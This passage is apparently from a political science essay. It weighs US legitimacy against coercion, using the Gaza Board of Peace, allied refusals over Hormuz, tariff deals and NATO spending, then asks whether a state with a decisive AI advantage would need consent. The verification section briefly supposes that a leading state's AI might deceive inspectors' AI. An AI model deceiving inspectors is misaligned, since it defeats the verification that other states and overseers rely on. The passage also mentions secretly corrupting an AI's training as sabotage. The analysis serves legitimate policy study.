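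Of the 13 countries that voted for the resolution, only the United States and Pakistan are among the 28 members listed on the Board of Peace's website. Some of the others, such as Denmark, were not invited. But Britain, France, Greece and Slovenia voted for the resolution in November and declined to join in January. They accepted a temporary body for Gaza, but not a permanent one with a much wider purpose. Like the African governments in 1998, some of them cited the UN's own rules against a powerful state that had invoked the UN's authority.

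The Board has attracted few new members since. Frankel (2026), in *Who's on Trump's Board of Peace and who has said no*, counted 26 countries that had said by 28 January that they would join. The Board's own list has those 26 plus the United States and Israel. The United States also expects to pay more of the cost than it did in 1991. Trump pledged $10 billion of American money at the Board's first meeting in February, but CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will contribute $10 billion to Board of Peace* reported that it was unclear where the money would come from.

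The Council's approval has not made the parties to the war comply. In July 2026 Hamas accepted a 15-point plan to give up its weapons and hand over the government of Gaza, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), but it had not disarmed by the end of November. By then, local health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began. On 17 November the Board warned the Council that the ceasefire was at risk, according to Associated Press' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026).

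Israel approved an "initial pilot" of the stabilization force on 29 November, more than a year after the Council authorized the force. Lee and Magdy (2026), in *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments*, report that this followed months of American pressure and that the first troops will come from Morocco and Uganda. Uganda is not a member of the Board, so the Council's mandate may have made it easier for Uganda to contribute troops without joining. Israel had still not admitted the civil administration that the Board created for Gaza, and rebuilding had largely stalled. Israel and Hamas each think their security depends on what the other does first, and a Council vote cannot change that.

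The Council's authorization expires on 31 December 2027, and what happens next may show how much its approval matters to other countries. Under the charter, the Board also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless its chairman, Trump, renews it, so he could keep it running in 2028 without the Council's approval. If the countries supplying troops and money stayed, they would probably have been cooperating mainly for the sake of their relations with Washington or their interests in Gaza. If they left and cited the expired mandate, that would be good evidence that they needed the Council's approval, though perhaps only to justify their cooperation at home.

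## What a dominant state loses when others stop accepting its lead

A state strong enough to act without the Security Council's approval may also be strong enough to get most of what it wants from countries that no longer accept its lead. If so, losing legitimacy does it little harm. The United States in 2025 and 2026 is an unusually good test of this, because foreign confidence in it fell steeply while its military and economic strength changed far less.

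### When lost legitimacy becomes a crisis

In *International Crises of Legitimacy*, Reus-Smit (2007) defines a crisis of legitimacy as a situation in which so few others regard a state's or institution's conduct as rightful that it must adapt or lose power. It can adapt by bringing its aims and conduct closer to what others expect, or it can fall back on threats and payments. Politicians use the phrase more loosely, for almost any kind of unpopularity.

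Reus-Smit thinks a dominant state can end a crisis of legitimacy only by changing its aims and conduct, since a state that relies on threats and payments can never stop making them. A crisis that the state contains this way is chronic and can last for decades, but it becomes acute when the state runs out of threats and payments. Meanwhile, the state loses the active help with its projects and the routine compliance that other states would give if they accepted its lead, and it faces more opposition.

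A state also needs legitimacy wherever it wants to act. Reus-Smit gives the example of the George W. Bush administration, which had worldwide aims but drew support mostly from American conservatives, large companies and a few staunch allies.

The idea of a chronic crisis makes Reus-Smit's theory hard to refute. If a dominant state rules by threats for thirty years, he can call it a contained crisis and a realist can call it success. The theory is testable only if some losses appear well before a collapse. The first loss should be other states' active help, because that is the hardest thing to get by threats.

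### Why a dominant state needs hypocrisy

To win acceptance, a dominant state has to claim that it follows principles, and those principles will eventually conflict with its interests. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) argues that hypocrisy is then both useful and dangerous. Used with judgment, it lets the state make exceptions for itself while preserving the principle for others, but unrestrained use destroys the legitimacy that the principle was supposed to provide. Finnemore adds that a dominant state gives away power in any case when it seeks legitimacy, because other states decide whether to grant it, and the institutions it builds to make its power acceptable develop rules it cannot fully control.

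*Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) reproduces an article by Farrell and Finnemore on American hypocrisy. The United States pressed other countries to give up nuclear weapons programmes while accepting Israel's arsenal and making a nuclear energy deal with India. Allies seldom complained in public because they benefited from the American-led order, feared retaliation, and worried that criticism would push Washington into openly selfish policies. Most American politicians did not notice the double standard, and their sincerity made it more effective.

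The article predicted that leaks would end this arrangement. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, released documents confirming that the United States hacked Chinese computers. China had avoided making the accusation openly but now had good reason to, and Washington dropped its campaign to shame China over hacking. The damage did not last long. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in September 2015 the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking.

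Farrell and Finnemore thought the United States could respond to the exposure of its hypocrisy by living up to its principles or by admitting that it pursued its own interests. They warned that if it openly admitted this, other governments would conclude that Washington was no longer committed to the order it led. Those governments would then follow its example, and decades of cooperation could unravel. President Trump has come close to such an admission. The Lowy Institute's *Trump has swapped "productive hypocrisy" for crude exercises of power* argues that America has become more honest but behaves as it did before. That overstates the continuity, since no recent predecessor threatened to take territory from an ally.

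Critics doubt that hypocrisy ever did dominant states much harm. One, quoted in *More on US hypocrisy*, points out that other countries stayed loyal to the American-led order throughout the post-Cold War era, even when they opposed what Washington did. An article in War on the Rocks questions whether anyone has proved that hypocrisy harms a state's position, and notes that the British were notorious for it when they ran an empire. These are good objections, but they don't settle what happens when a dominant state stops professing principles, because the American and British governments in these examples still professed them.

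A state that professes no principles is harder to shame, but it also has no basis for telling others that they ought to follow it. It can appeal only to what they might gain or fear.

### A long decline or a sudden one

Lake (2018), in *International Legitimacy Lost?*, argues that American authority was decaying before Trump took office. The interests of the United States and its closest allies had been drifting apart for decades. Lake's theory is that states defer in exchange for order, and as interests diverge, the order Washington supplies is worth less to its allies. Within the United States, a populist and economically nationalist coalition had also risen against the internationalists who had prevailed since the Second World War. Any international order benefits some groups more than others, and groups inside the dominant state that lose from it can vote against it. Lake therefore calls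 Trump a manifestation of the decline and not its cause.

Opinion polls support only part of this. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted from February to May. In the median country, 23 per cent had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, and 32 per cent thought the United States considered the interests of countries like theirs. The share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent.

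The share of Germans who called the United States reliable rose from 72 per cent in 2021 to 83 per cent in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, then fell to 39 per cent by 2026. A gradual change in interests would hardly produce such a large fall in four years, and it would not explain the earlier rise. Foreign opinion seems to follow presidents and events closely.

Lake's point about American politics holds up better. If a nationalist coalition can win any election, allies can rely on an American promise only until the next election, and those that have seen Trump win twice have reason to discount promises from a friendlier successor. Lake's account would gain support if opinion of the United States recovered under a new president while allied governments kept reducing their dependence on it.

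No question in the survey is about whether the United States has a right to lead. People who call a partner reliable are predicting its behaviour, much like reputation in Guzman's theory. The question about other countries' interests comes closer to legitimacy, because few people would accept the lead of a state that they think ignores their interests. The survey also covers the general public rather than the officials who decide whether to comply.

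### Defence spending

In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence by 2035, with 3.5 points for their armed forces and 1.5 for related items such as infrastructure. They did so under pressure from Trump, according to Gulf Times' *Nato defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026).

Compliance then rose. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that Canada and the European members raised core spending by nearly 20 per cent in 2025. Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026) gives a further increase of 11 per cent for 2026, to $634 billion. The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025) shows every ally above the old 2 per cent target, although NATO officials have questioned the figures from Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic.

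Trump's pressure cannot explain all of this, because NATO had estimated a rise of about 18 per cent for 2024 before he returned to office. The differences between countries also suggest other causes. The table compares the survey results from Wike and colleagues with the spending plans that Gulf Times and Tu.no describe.

| Country | Called the United States reliable, 2022 and 2026 | Defence spending |
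|---|---|---|
| Poland | 85%, then 57% | On course to reach the full 5% in 2026 |
| Greece | 52%, then 48% | On course to reach the full 5% in 2026 |
| Germany | 83%, then 39% | Doubling to over €200 billion by 2030 |
| Britain | 82%, then 49% | An extra £15 billion, one-third of it unfunded |
| Italy | 73%, then 34% | 2.8% in 2026, with most of the increase from domestic security |
| France | 62%, then 27% | Rising from about 2% to 2.5% by 2030 |
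| Spain | 68%, then 31% | Refuses to exceed 2.1% |

All seven governments faced the same American president. Poland borders Russian territory, Greece has armed itself against Turkey for decades, and Germany has room to borrow. France and Italy have large debts and are further from Russia. Trust in the United States predicts little, since Germans lost more of it than anyone else in the table and their government is still rearming quickly. The most likely motive is fear of Russia, which Trump increased by making allies doubt that the United States would defend them.

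The spending does not look like obedience to a rule that governments have internalized. Some observers quoted by Gulf Times expect arms makers to hesitate to build new factories until they are sure the money will keep coming, because the 5 per cent target could change after Trump leaves office. Higher spending is also an ambiguous sign of deference, since a European country that buys its own air defences pleases Washington now but will need it less in ten years.

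### Help in the war against Iran

Requests for active help test legitimacy better than spending targets do. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and that Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Trump asked other countries to help reopen it. Germany, Spain and Italy said they had no immediate plans to send ships, according to KSL's *US allies rebuff Trump's request for support in Strait of Hormuz*. Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Wary of Joining Trump's Strait of Hormuz Mission* (2026) adds that Japan had no plans to send escorts and that European Union ministers would not extend their Red Sea naval mission to the strait.

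Allies were more willing to let the United States use existing bases. In Dominican Republic Post's *Iran accuses NATO of 'complicity' in US war* (2026), NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, says that between 4,000 and 5,000 American aircraft took off from European bases during six weeks of war. Romania cut commercial flights to make room for American tankers. Rutte was trying to calm Trump and had reason to stress the help. But Spain closed its airspace to American military aircraft and Italy turned some away from one base, according to Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz* (2026). Poland, one of the most pro-American countries in Europe, would not send its Patriot air defence systems to the Middle East, as Al Jazeera's *How are NATO allies pushing back against Trump's Iran war demands?* reported.

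Routine compliance therefore mostly held while active help was scarce, and Reus-Smit's theory would lead us to expect losses in that order. Several governments also gave reasons for refusing that concerned rightfulness. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said "It is not our war; we did not start it." A PBS analysis contrasts the refusals with the war over Kuwait, for which the United States had obtained an international mandate. *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol* (McLeary and Webber, 2026) reports that in late July allies were still declining to patrol the strait before a lasting ceasefire. *Europe resists US push for Hormuz patrol without a stable Iran ceasefire* (Ynet, 2026) links their wariness to Washington's failure to consult them before the war.

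Self-interest explains the same pattern nearly as well. Allies risk little by opening a base, but a warship in the strait can be sunk. An expert quoted by Middle East Eye asked why NATO countries would expose themselves to Iran when Tehran might end up deciding whose ships could pass. Many of the same allies stayed out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when trust in the United States had not fallen as far. The refusals show that American pressure has limits, but a more popular president might have received many of them too.

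Intelligence sharing is a clearer case, because it puts no ships at risk. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. A month later CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on some information about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought the American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report. If it is correct, British officials withheld help because of a legal rule, though they may have feared prosecution as well as believed in the rule.

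### Tariffs, weapons and new partners

The trade agreements of 2025 are the strongest evidence that pressure works without legitimacy. In July the European Union accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports to the United States, after Trump threatened 30 per cent, and agreed to drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Japan accepted the same rate and promised $550 billion of investment, and South Korea promised $350 billion. The French prime minister, François Bayrou, called the European agreement "a dark day" and an act of submission. China, which could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need, resisted the tariffs until the two sides agreed to a truce. How far governments complied depended on their bargaining strength, as realists would expect.

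The concessions may be worth less than they seem. The EU also said its companies would invest $600 billion in the United States, but the European Commission cannot order them to. In January 2026 the European Parliament suspended work on its part of the agreement when Trump threatened new tariffs over Greenland. A month later the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorize them. Trump announced replacement tariffs under another law the same day, so the ruling did not show which partners would keep their promises without a threat.

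European arms purchases give mixed evidence of whether allies are turning away from the United States, sometimes within one country. In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, and in October it ordered 16 more American F-35 fighters. Denmark gave price and delivery time as its reasons for the air defence choice, so not every decision to buy European weapons is a rejection of American leadership. Spain ruled out the F-35. The EU has set up a €150 billion loan fund for weapons and limits parts from most outside countries to 35 per cent of the cost. The best-known statistics will be slow to show any change because they record deliveries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the United States supplied 64 per cent of the arms imported by NATO's European members in 2020–24, up from 52 per cent in the previous five years,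 but those deliveries mostly came from orders placed years before.

Governments have also been looking for other trading partners. In January 2026 the EU signed an agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, after more than 25 years of talks, and concluded another with India. In the same month Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China eased its duties on Canadian canola. Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went further. Hedges, in *The Predatory Hegemon (w/ Stephen Walt)*, argues that American pressure is pushing countries closer to other powers, above all China. So far the largest European agreements are with countries aligned with neither the United States nor China, and negotiations began long before Trump took office, though his tariffs probably helped conclude them.

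Diversifying in this way is self-interested. It shows that governments expect the United States to make burdensome demands in future, and they could expect the same of a state whose leadership they had never thought rightful.

### Organizations the United States has left

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the UN's climate convention. The country formally left the World Health Organization (WHO) two weeks later. Very few governments followed, though Argentina announced that it would also leave the WHO. In May 2025, after Trump had given notice of the WHO withdrawal, the remaining members approved an agreement on preparing for pandemics by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and raised their dues by 20 per cent.

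After the United States left the World Health Organization, the other members kept cooperating and in some ways supported the organization more. They may believe in it, or they may only want early warning of epidemics. They had more trouble replacing American money than American leadership, and the organization had to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

*Whither the World Order* quotes the argument that a country which leaves international rule-making bodies gives up the right to write the rules, and that China or Europe will then set the standards American companies must meet. Events at the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, complicate this argument. In April 2025, after the American delegation walked out of the talks, members voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for their carbon emissions. Before the final vote, due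 in October, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The United States had stopped a rule that most members wanted, without claiming that they owed it deference. But blocking a rule is easier than making one, because it takes a few dozen frightened or reluctant governments on one day, whereas a new rule needs many governments to draft it, adopt it and enforce it for years.

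### Whether the costs come later

People who think pressure is enough can point to most of this record: allies are spending more, trading partners accepted higher tariffs, American aircraft flew from European bases, and a shipping rule stalled. They can also cite Brooks and Wohlforth's 2005 paper, *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, which examined the claims that acting alone would unite other states against the United States, waste opportunities for cooperation and undermine the legitimacy of its order. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that these arguments did not establish that the costs of acting alone were high, although most scholars of world politics believed they were. No coalition against American power formed among its allies in the following two decades.

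Others think the losses have not appeared yet. Quillette's *Power Without Principle* (2026) criticizes a defence of Trump's foreign policy by Tod Lindberg and Corban Teague, and argues that the administration does not know how to turn American power into influence. A simple calculation shows why such a failure could go unnoticed for years.

Suppose an ally relies on American air defences, and giving in to the demands that come with them costs it d units a year. It could build its own system for 30 units, but that would take five years, during which it must keep giving in. If it values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, the saving from year five onwards is worth

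d × 0.9⁵ / (1 − 0.9) = 5.9d.

Building is worthwhile when 5.9d exceeds 30, or when d is more than about 5.1. An ally that expects demands of 4 a year would save only 23.6, so it keeps relying on the United States. An ally that expects demands of 6 would save 35.4, so it starts building. Both comply for the next five years. An observer who counted only compliance would see no difference between them until one suddenly stopped complying.

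The calculation also shows a limit of the argument about late costs. The ally builds because it expects expensive demands, whether or not it thinks the United States has a right to make them. Much of what commentators call lost legitimacy may therefore be lost trust. Legitimacy affects the calculation only if a government that accepts a dominant state's lead would tolerate higher demands before looking for a way out.

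Several kinds of evidence should separate the two readings over the next five to ten years.

| Evidence | If pressure is enough | If the costs come late |
|---|---|---|
| New orders for fighters, air defences and satellites | Allies keep buying American | The American share of orders falls first, and its share of deliveries years later |
| Tariff agreements | Partners deliver the promised investment and renew the terms | Partners delay, and withdraw once they have other markets |
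| Threats of equal size | They win about as much in 2030 as in 2025 | They win less each time |
| Requests for ships, troops and intelligence | Allies help about as often as before 2025 | Allies help only when they are paid or threatened |

Weapons orders are the most useful early sign of whether other states still accept a dominant state's lead, because a country that buys a fighter jet depends on the manufacturer for spare parts and software for thirty years or more. Defence budgets will be a less useful sign until the threat from Russia changes.

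Separating lost legitimacy from lost trust will take a different test. Suppose a later president consults allies, keeps agreements for several years and then asks for help with something that brings them little direct benefit. Governments that had only lost trust in the United States should start to help again as the new record grows. If they believe that it has no right to lead, they should still refuse, and their internal papers should record that as the reason.

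## What could give a state with decisive AI authority and not only power

The United States still needs foreign bases, markets and intelligence, so it loses something when allies refuse to help. A state with a decisive AI advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to override all other states combined, might need none of these. No state has such a lead today. A state that gained one could probably make others comply whatever they thought of it, but they might never accept its rule as rightful, and it might not care whether they did.

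### Whether one state could get that far ahead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of military lead. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could disable another country's power grid and water supply, but nuclear-armed states could still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might give a state this monopoly, especially if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up.

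According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), AI would give a state decisive power only if its military capability grew too fast for rivals to keep pace and left nuclear powers unable to retaliate. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay prompted by a public debate over whether one AI company could come to dominate, also emphasizes speed, arguing that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon succeeded while they moved faster than their enemies could unite and failed once they slowed down. On this view, a transition to superintelligence that takes decades would give other countries time to form a coalition.

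In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal points out that some researchers doubt superintelligence will arrive soon. He reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had about 15 per cent. This large lead would not stop a Chinese or Russian missile. Private companies also hold most of the expertise, so a government would have to control its own AI companies before it could use their lead against other states.

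Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage any attempt at a strategic monopoly. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of the AI, then openly attack its data centres with cyberweapons and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It works only if rivals notice the danger in time and are willing to risk war over it. A government could miss rapid progress inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers, or hesitate until it was too late.

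How much a rival would risk also depends on what it expects the leader to do after winning. A rival has good reason to attack if it expects subjugation, and much less if it expects fair treatment. Other states' opinion of the leader could therefore affect whether it gains a decisive advantage.

### Whether such a state would need legitimacy

A state that already had a decisive AI advantage might gain little from legitimacy. Earlier rulers sought consent largely because they could not watch everyone, but a state could use AI to watch far more people at far lower cost.

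Suppose a dominant state forbids others to train AI models above a certain size and has 20,000 data centres to monitor. If it rules by fear, it must check all of them every year, but if other governments accept the rule as right, it can check one in a hundred. Legitimacy then saves the state 19,800 inspections a year, which is $990 million if human inspectors cost $50,000 a visit but only $990,000 if an automated check costs $50.

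Punishment could also require less force. A state that detects nearly every breach does not need the huge, implausible threats that make up for rare detection, and it could freeze one ministry's computers instead of bombing a capital. Resentment would matter less too. In the example of ten discontented states, nine spoke out only because another had done so first, so a ruler that could identify and silence the first state would not face the other nine. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

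Force is still a poor way to get honest information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they think. Fear can also suppress practical warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a dangerous new respiratory illness, even though China had some of the world's most extensive surveillance. AI could help by reading far more messages than any police force, but people who know this will be careful about what they write, and AI cannot read warnings that frightened officials decide not to write down.

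Willing cooperation is harder to assess, because AI might replace it. A state with millions of capable AI workers would have less use for foreign scientists, soldiers or factory managers. Until then, it would depend heavily on other countries. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Threats could keep these companies' engineers at work but would be unlikely to make them solve problems that nobody else understands.

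Support at home might come to matter less in the same way. Autonomous weapons and AI administrators could replace the guards whose loyalty, in Weber's account, even a tyrant needs. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to dominate foreign states would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. For now, governments depend on people who can refuse. Segal describes how the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while those models were supporting American operations in Iran.

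The argument that coercion would be easy is therefore fairly convincing for a state that already has a decisive advantage, but much less so for one still trying to get it. Until it succeeds, rivals can sabotage its data centres, suppliers can withhold machines, and its own engineers can resign. This is when its leaders have most to gain from being accepted. They may have other reasons to want acceptance later, such as pride or conscience, but those depend on who the leaders are.

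### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A state that wants acceptance while it is gaining power will probably promise not to abuse that power. The promise is hard to believe because nobody could punish the state for breaking it later, a difficulty that political scientists call a commitment problem.

The earlier example of a tariff agreement shows how dominance weakens a state's promises. If cheating is again worth 5 and keeping the agreement is worth 3, a state keeps its word only if its discount factor is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − P), where P is what it gets each year after trust is lost. Dominance raises P, and therefore the required discount factor, because the other side can no longer do much harm by retaliating.

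- If P = 1, the threshold is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so a moderately patient state keeps its word.
- If P = 2.9, it is 2 / 2.1 = 0.95, and only a very patient state does.
- If P = 3, it is 2 / 2 = 1, and any state that values this year's benefits above next year's cheats.

James Fearon argued in 1995 that commitment problems can cause wars. A declining state may attack a rising one because it expects to be at the other's mercy later. Suppose a rival values its independence at 100 units. If it sabotages the leader's AI project, it is certain to keep its independence but loses 30 units to retaliation, which leaves it with 70. If it does nothing, it keeps its independence only if the leader honours its promise to respect it. If the chance of that is q, doing nothing has an expected value of 100q, so the rival holds back only if q is at least 0.7. Measures that raised q from 0.5 to 0.8 would prevent the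 sabotage.

G. John Ikenberry proposed such measures in *After Victory* (2001), which studies states that have just won a major war and are, for a while, much stronger than everyone else. Such a state can dominate the others, withdraw, or bind itself through institutions that limit how it uses its power. If it binds itself, weaker states get protection from domination and a say in decisions, and in return they accept an order that favours the leader. The leader avoids having to coerce them constantly and keeps that order after its strength declines. Ikenberry thought the United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the international economic institutions, and that its open democracy made its promises easier to believe because allies could watch and lobby its government.

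The United States has since shown that such institutions can bind it only loosely, by invading Iraq without the Security Council's approval and leaving dozens of international organizations. A decisive AI advantage would also remove much of the reason Ikenberry gives for victorious states to accept limits. He argues that they expect their lead to fade, so they give up some of their present power for a better future. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first state to gain a strategic monopoly might keep its lead for years or indefinitely. Such a state would have little reason to prepare for decline, even though other states would then have the greatest need for it to accept limits.

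### Who could enforce each binding

Institutions could bind a state with a decisive AI advantage only if somebody could enforce the limits. Shared control comes closest, because other states could stop the leader without its permission. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches that would let several states shut down a dangerous AI project. Britain had a similar arrangement from 1959 to 1963, when American Thor missiles on its soil could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. The British could stop those missiles, but the United States had many others. An off-switch would likewise protect other states only if the leader could not run a copy of the system elsewhere. Shared control would therefore restrain the leader by preventing it from having a decisive advantage alone.

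Outside verification can reveal a breach but cannot stop it. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems inspect a site and report only whether it complies, so that no secrets leak. Verification would be useful while other states could still respond with sabotage or sanctions. Once one state was far ahead, its AI might deceive the inspectors' AI, and the inspectors could do little even with an accurate report.

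Judges, legislators, officials and voters can enforce domestic law without relying on foreign power. They could remove a president who broke a promise to other countries. But foreigners do not vote, and a leader can often find another legal route, as Trump did when he replaced the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. Domestic law would also fail if the leader used AI to escape control at home, as Katzke and Futerman fear. It is probably the best protection for weaker states after one country has gained a decisive advantage, but it would last only as long as that country's constitution.

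A guarantee of access and benefits is more credible if the leader cannot take them back. The leader can stop a yearly payment or cut off an online service, but it cannot recall a medicine that other countries already know how to make or a model they have downloaded. Chips are in between. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that check their location and disable themselves if smuggled abroad, but a manufacturer could use the same feature to switch off a whole country's computers. Other countries would be better off with an older model they could keep, though it would hardly protect them from a much stronger one.

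A right to leave is of little use to a country that has no other source of advanced AI. If countries could turn to a second supplier or manage with their own models, the leader would have to treat them well enough to keep them. Without an alternative, they could leave only for as long as the leader allowed it. The right would still help show why countries obey, because if they could leave safely and without losing much but stayed, fear would no longer explain their obedience.

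All five bindings are easier to enforce before one state pulls decisively ahead. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, doubts that governments will build strong institutions in time. He argues that major changes in global order have usually needed a crisis, as the United Nations needed the Second World War. He also cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives and about a hundred belonged to none. Those hundred states would have little say in how others restrained a leading state.

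### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which looked decisive. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect and license the rest. Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

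Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a treaty banning nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would work out controls separately. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition kept the plan from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

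The plan combined shared control with outside verification, but nobody could have enforced its last step, in which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would first have had to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its weapons programme. If Washington had then decided to keep its bombs, the new authority could only have protested. Moscow also expected countries friendly to the United States to outvote it. Gromyko's proposal put a similar risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

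American conduct did not make the offer more convincing. Within weeks of Baruch's speech, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and President Truman signed a law that barred sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

Better guarantees might not have changed the result. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the United States promised. The American monopoly was also far from decisive, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union could refuse because it expected to catch up. A country with no hope of catching up with a leader in AI might accept a similar plan, but that would be poor evidence that it thought the plan was rightful.

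The failure of the Baruch Plan, which left the main American concession until last, suggests how a better offer might work. Each side would make its concessions in stages, and at every stage the other could check that it had done so and respond if it had cheated. The leading state would have to make its largest concessions while others could still hold it to them.

### Whose AI rules people prefer

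Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied what kinds of AI rules people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each about work, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

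People chose one proposal from each pair, and they picked about 56 per cent of the proposals aimed at safety and 44 per cent of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

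The two countries most likely to gain a decisive AI advantage are therefore the two whose citizens showed no preference for international rules. Their governments would face little public pressure to commit to such rules, though the American result at least does not suggest public opposition. Support for the rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in work or policing, which is encouraging because those commitments would matter most for military AI.

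Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that match public preferences are more likely to win compliance, but in their experiment they did not measure compliance or ask about living under one foreign state's rules. Respondents who chose "national" regulation were presumably thinking of their own government, so even the Chinese result does not support rule by a single dominant state.

Surveys by the Pew Research Center come closer, because they name possible rule-makers. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports medians across 25 countries, so half the countries were above each figure and half below.

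| Who would regulate AI | Trust it to do so effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The European Union did well even outside its own borders, where the median was 48 per cent. It is much weaker in AI than the United States or China. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. People may trust the EU because they like its rules, or because it could not use AI to dominate them. If its weakness is part of the reason, the EU would lose some of that trust by taking the lead in AI.

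*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a newer Pew survey covering 37 countries. More than 50,000 people took part between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). Respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the US. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (CGTN, 2026), published by the Chinese state broadcaster, presents the survey as a victory, but the lead it reports covers 12 countries and regions, compared with Pew's 37. Pew did not survey Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan or Sri Lanka in 2025, so these results do not show that opinion there has moved towards China.

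People can also admire a country's technology without wanting to depend on it. The Next Web reports that a poll by the research firm Public First found a gap between admiration for Chinese AI and willingness to trust China with data. Over 75 per cent of those polled also wanted their data stored in their own country. If a dominant state offered everyone excellent AI run from its own data centres, many people would not want it.

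### Rule by an AI and rule by a state that has one

Other countries might react differently if the AI itself made decisions instead of enforcing a government's. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether a superintelligent AI could properly hold even limited authority, such as checking that states keep a treaty. He assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job and that humans formally keep the right to overrule it. He finds that four of his six conditions for such authority fail because of the gap in ability itself between the AI and humans, and that the other two depend on technical progress.

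The last column of the table applies his conditions to a human government with a decisive AI advantage.

| Condition | Rule by a superintelligent AI (Rost) | Rule by a state that has one |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails if human minds cannot follow the AI's reasoning | Can be met if officials give reasons of their own |
| Non-domination: people can contest the ruler's power | Fails because the AI far outperforms anyone who would contest it | Fails for foreigners, who could not resist the state |
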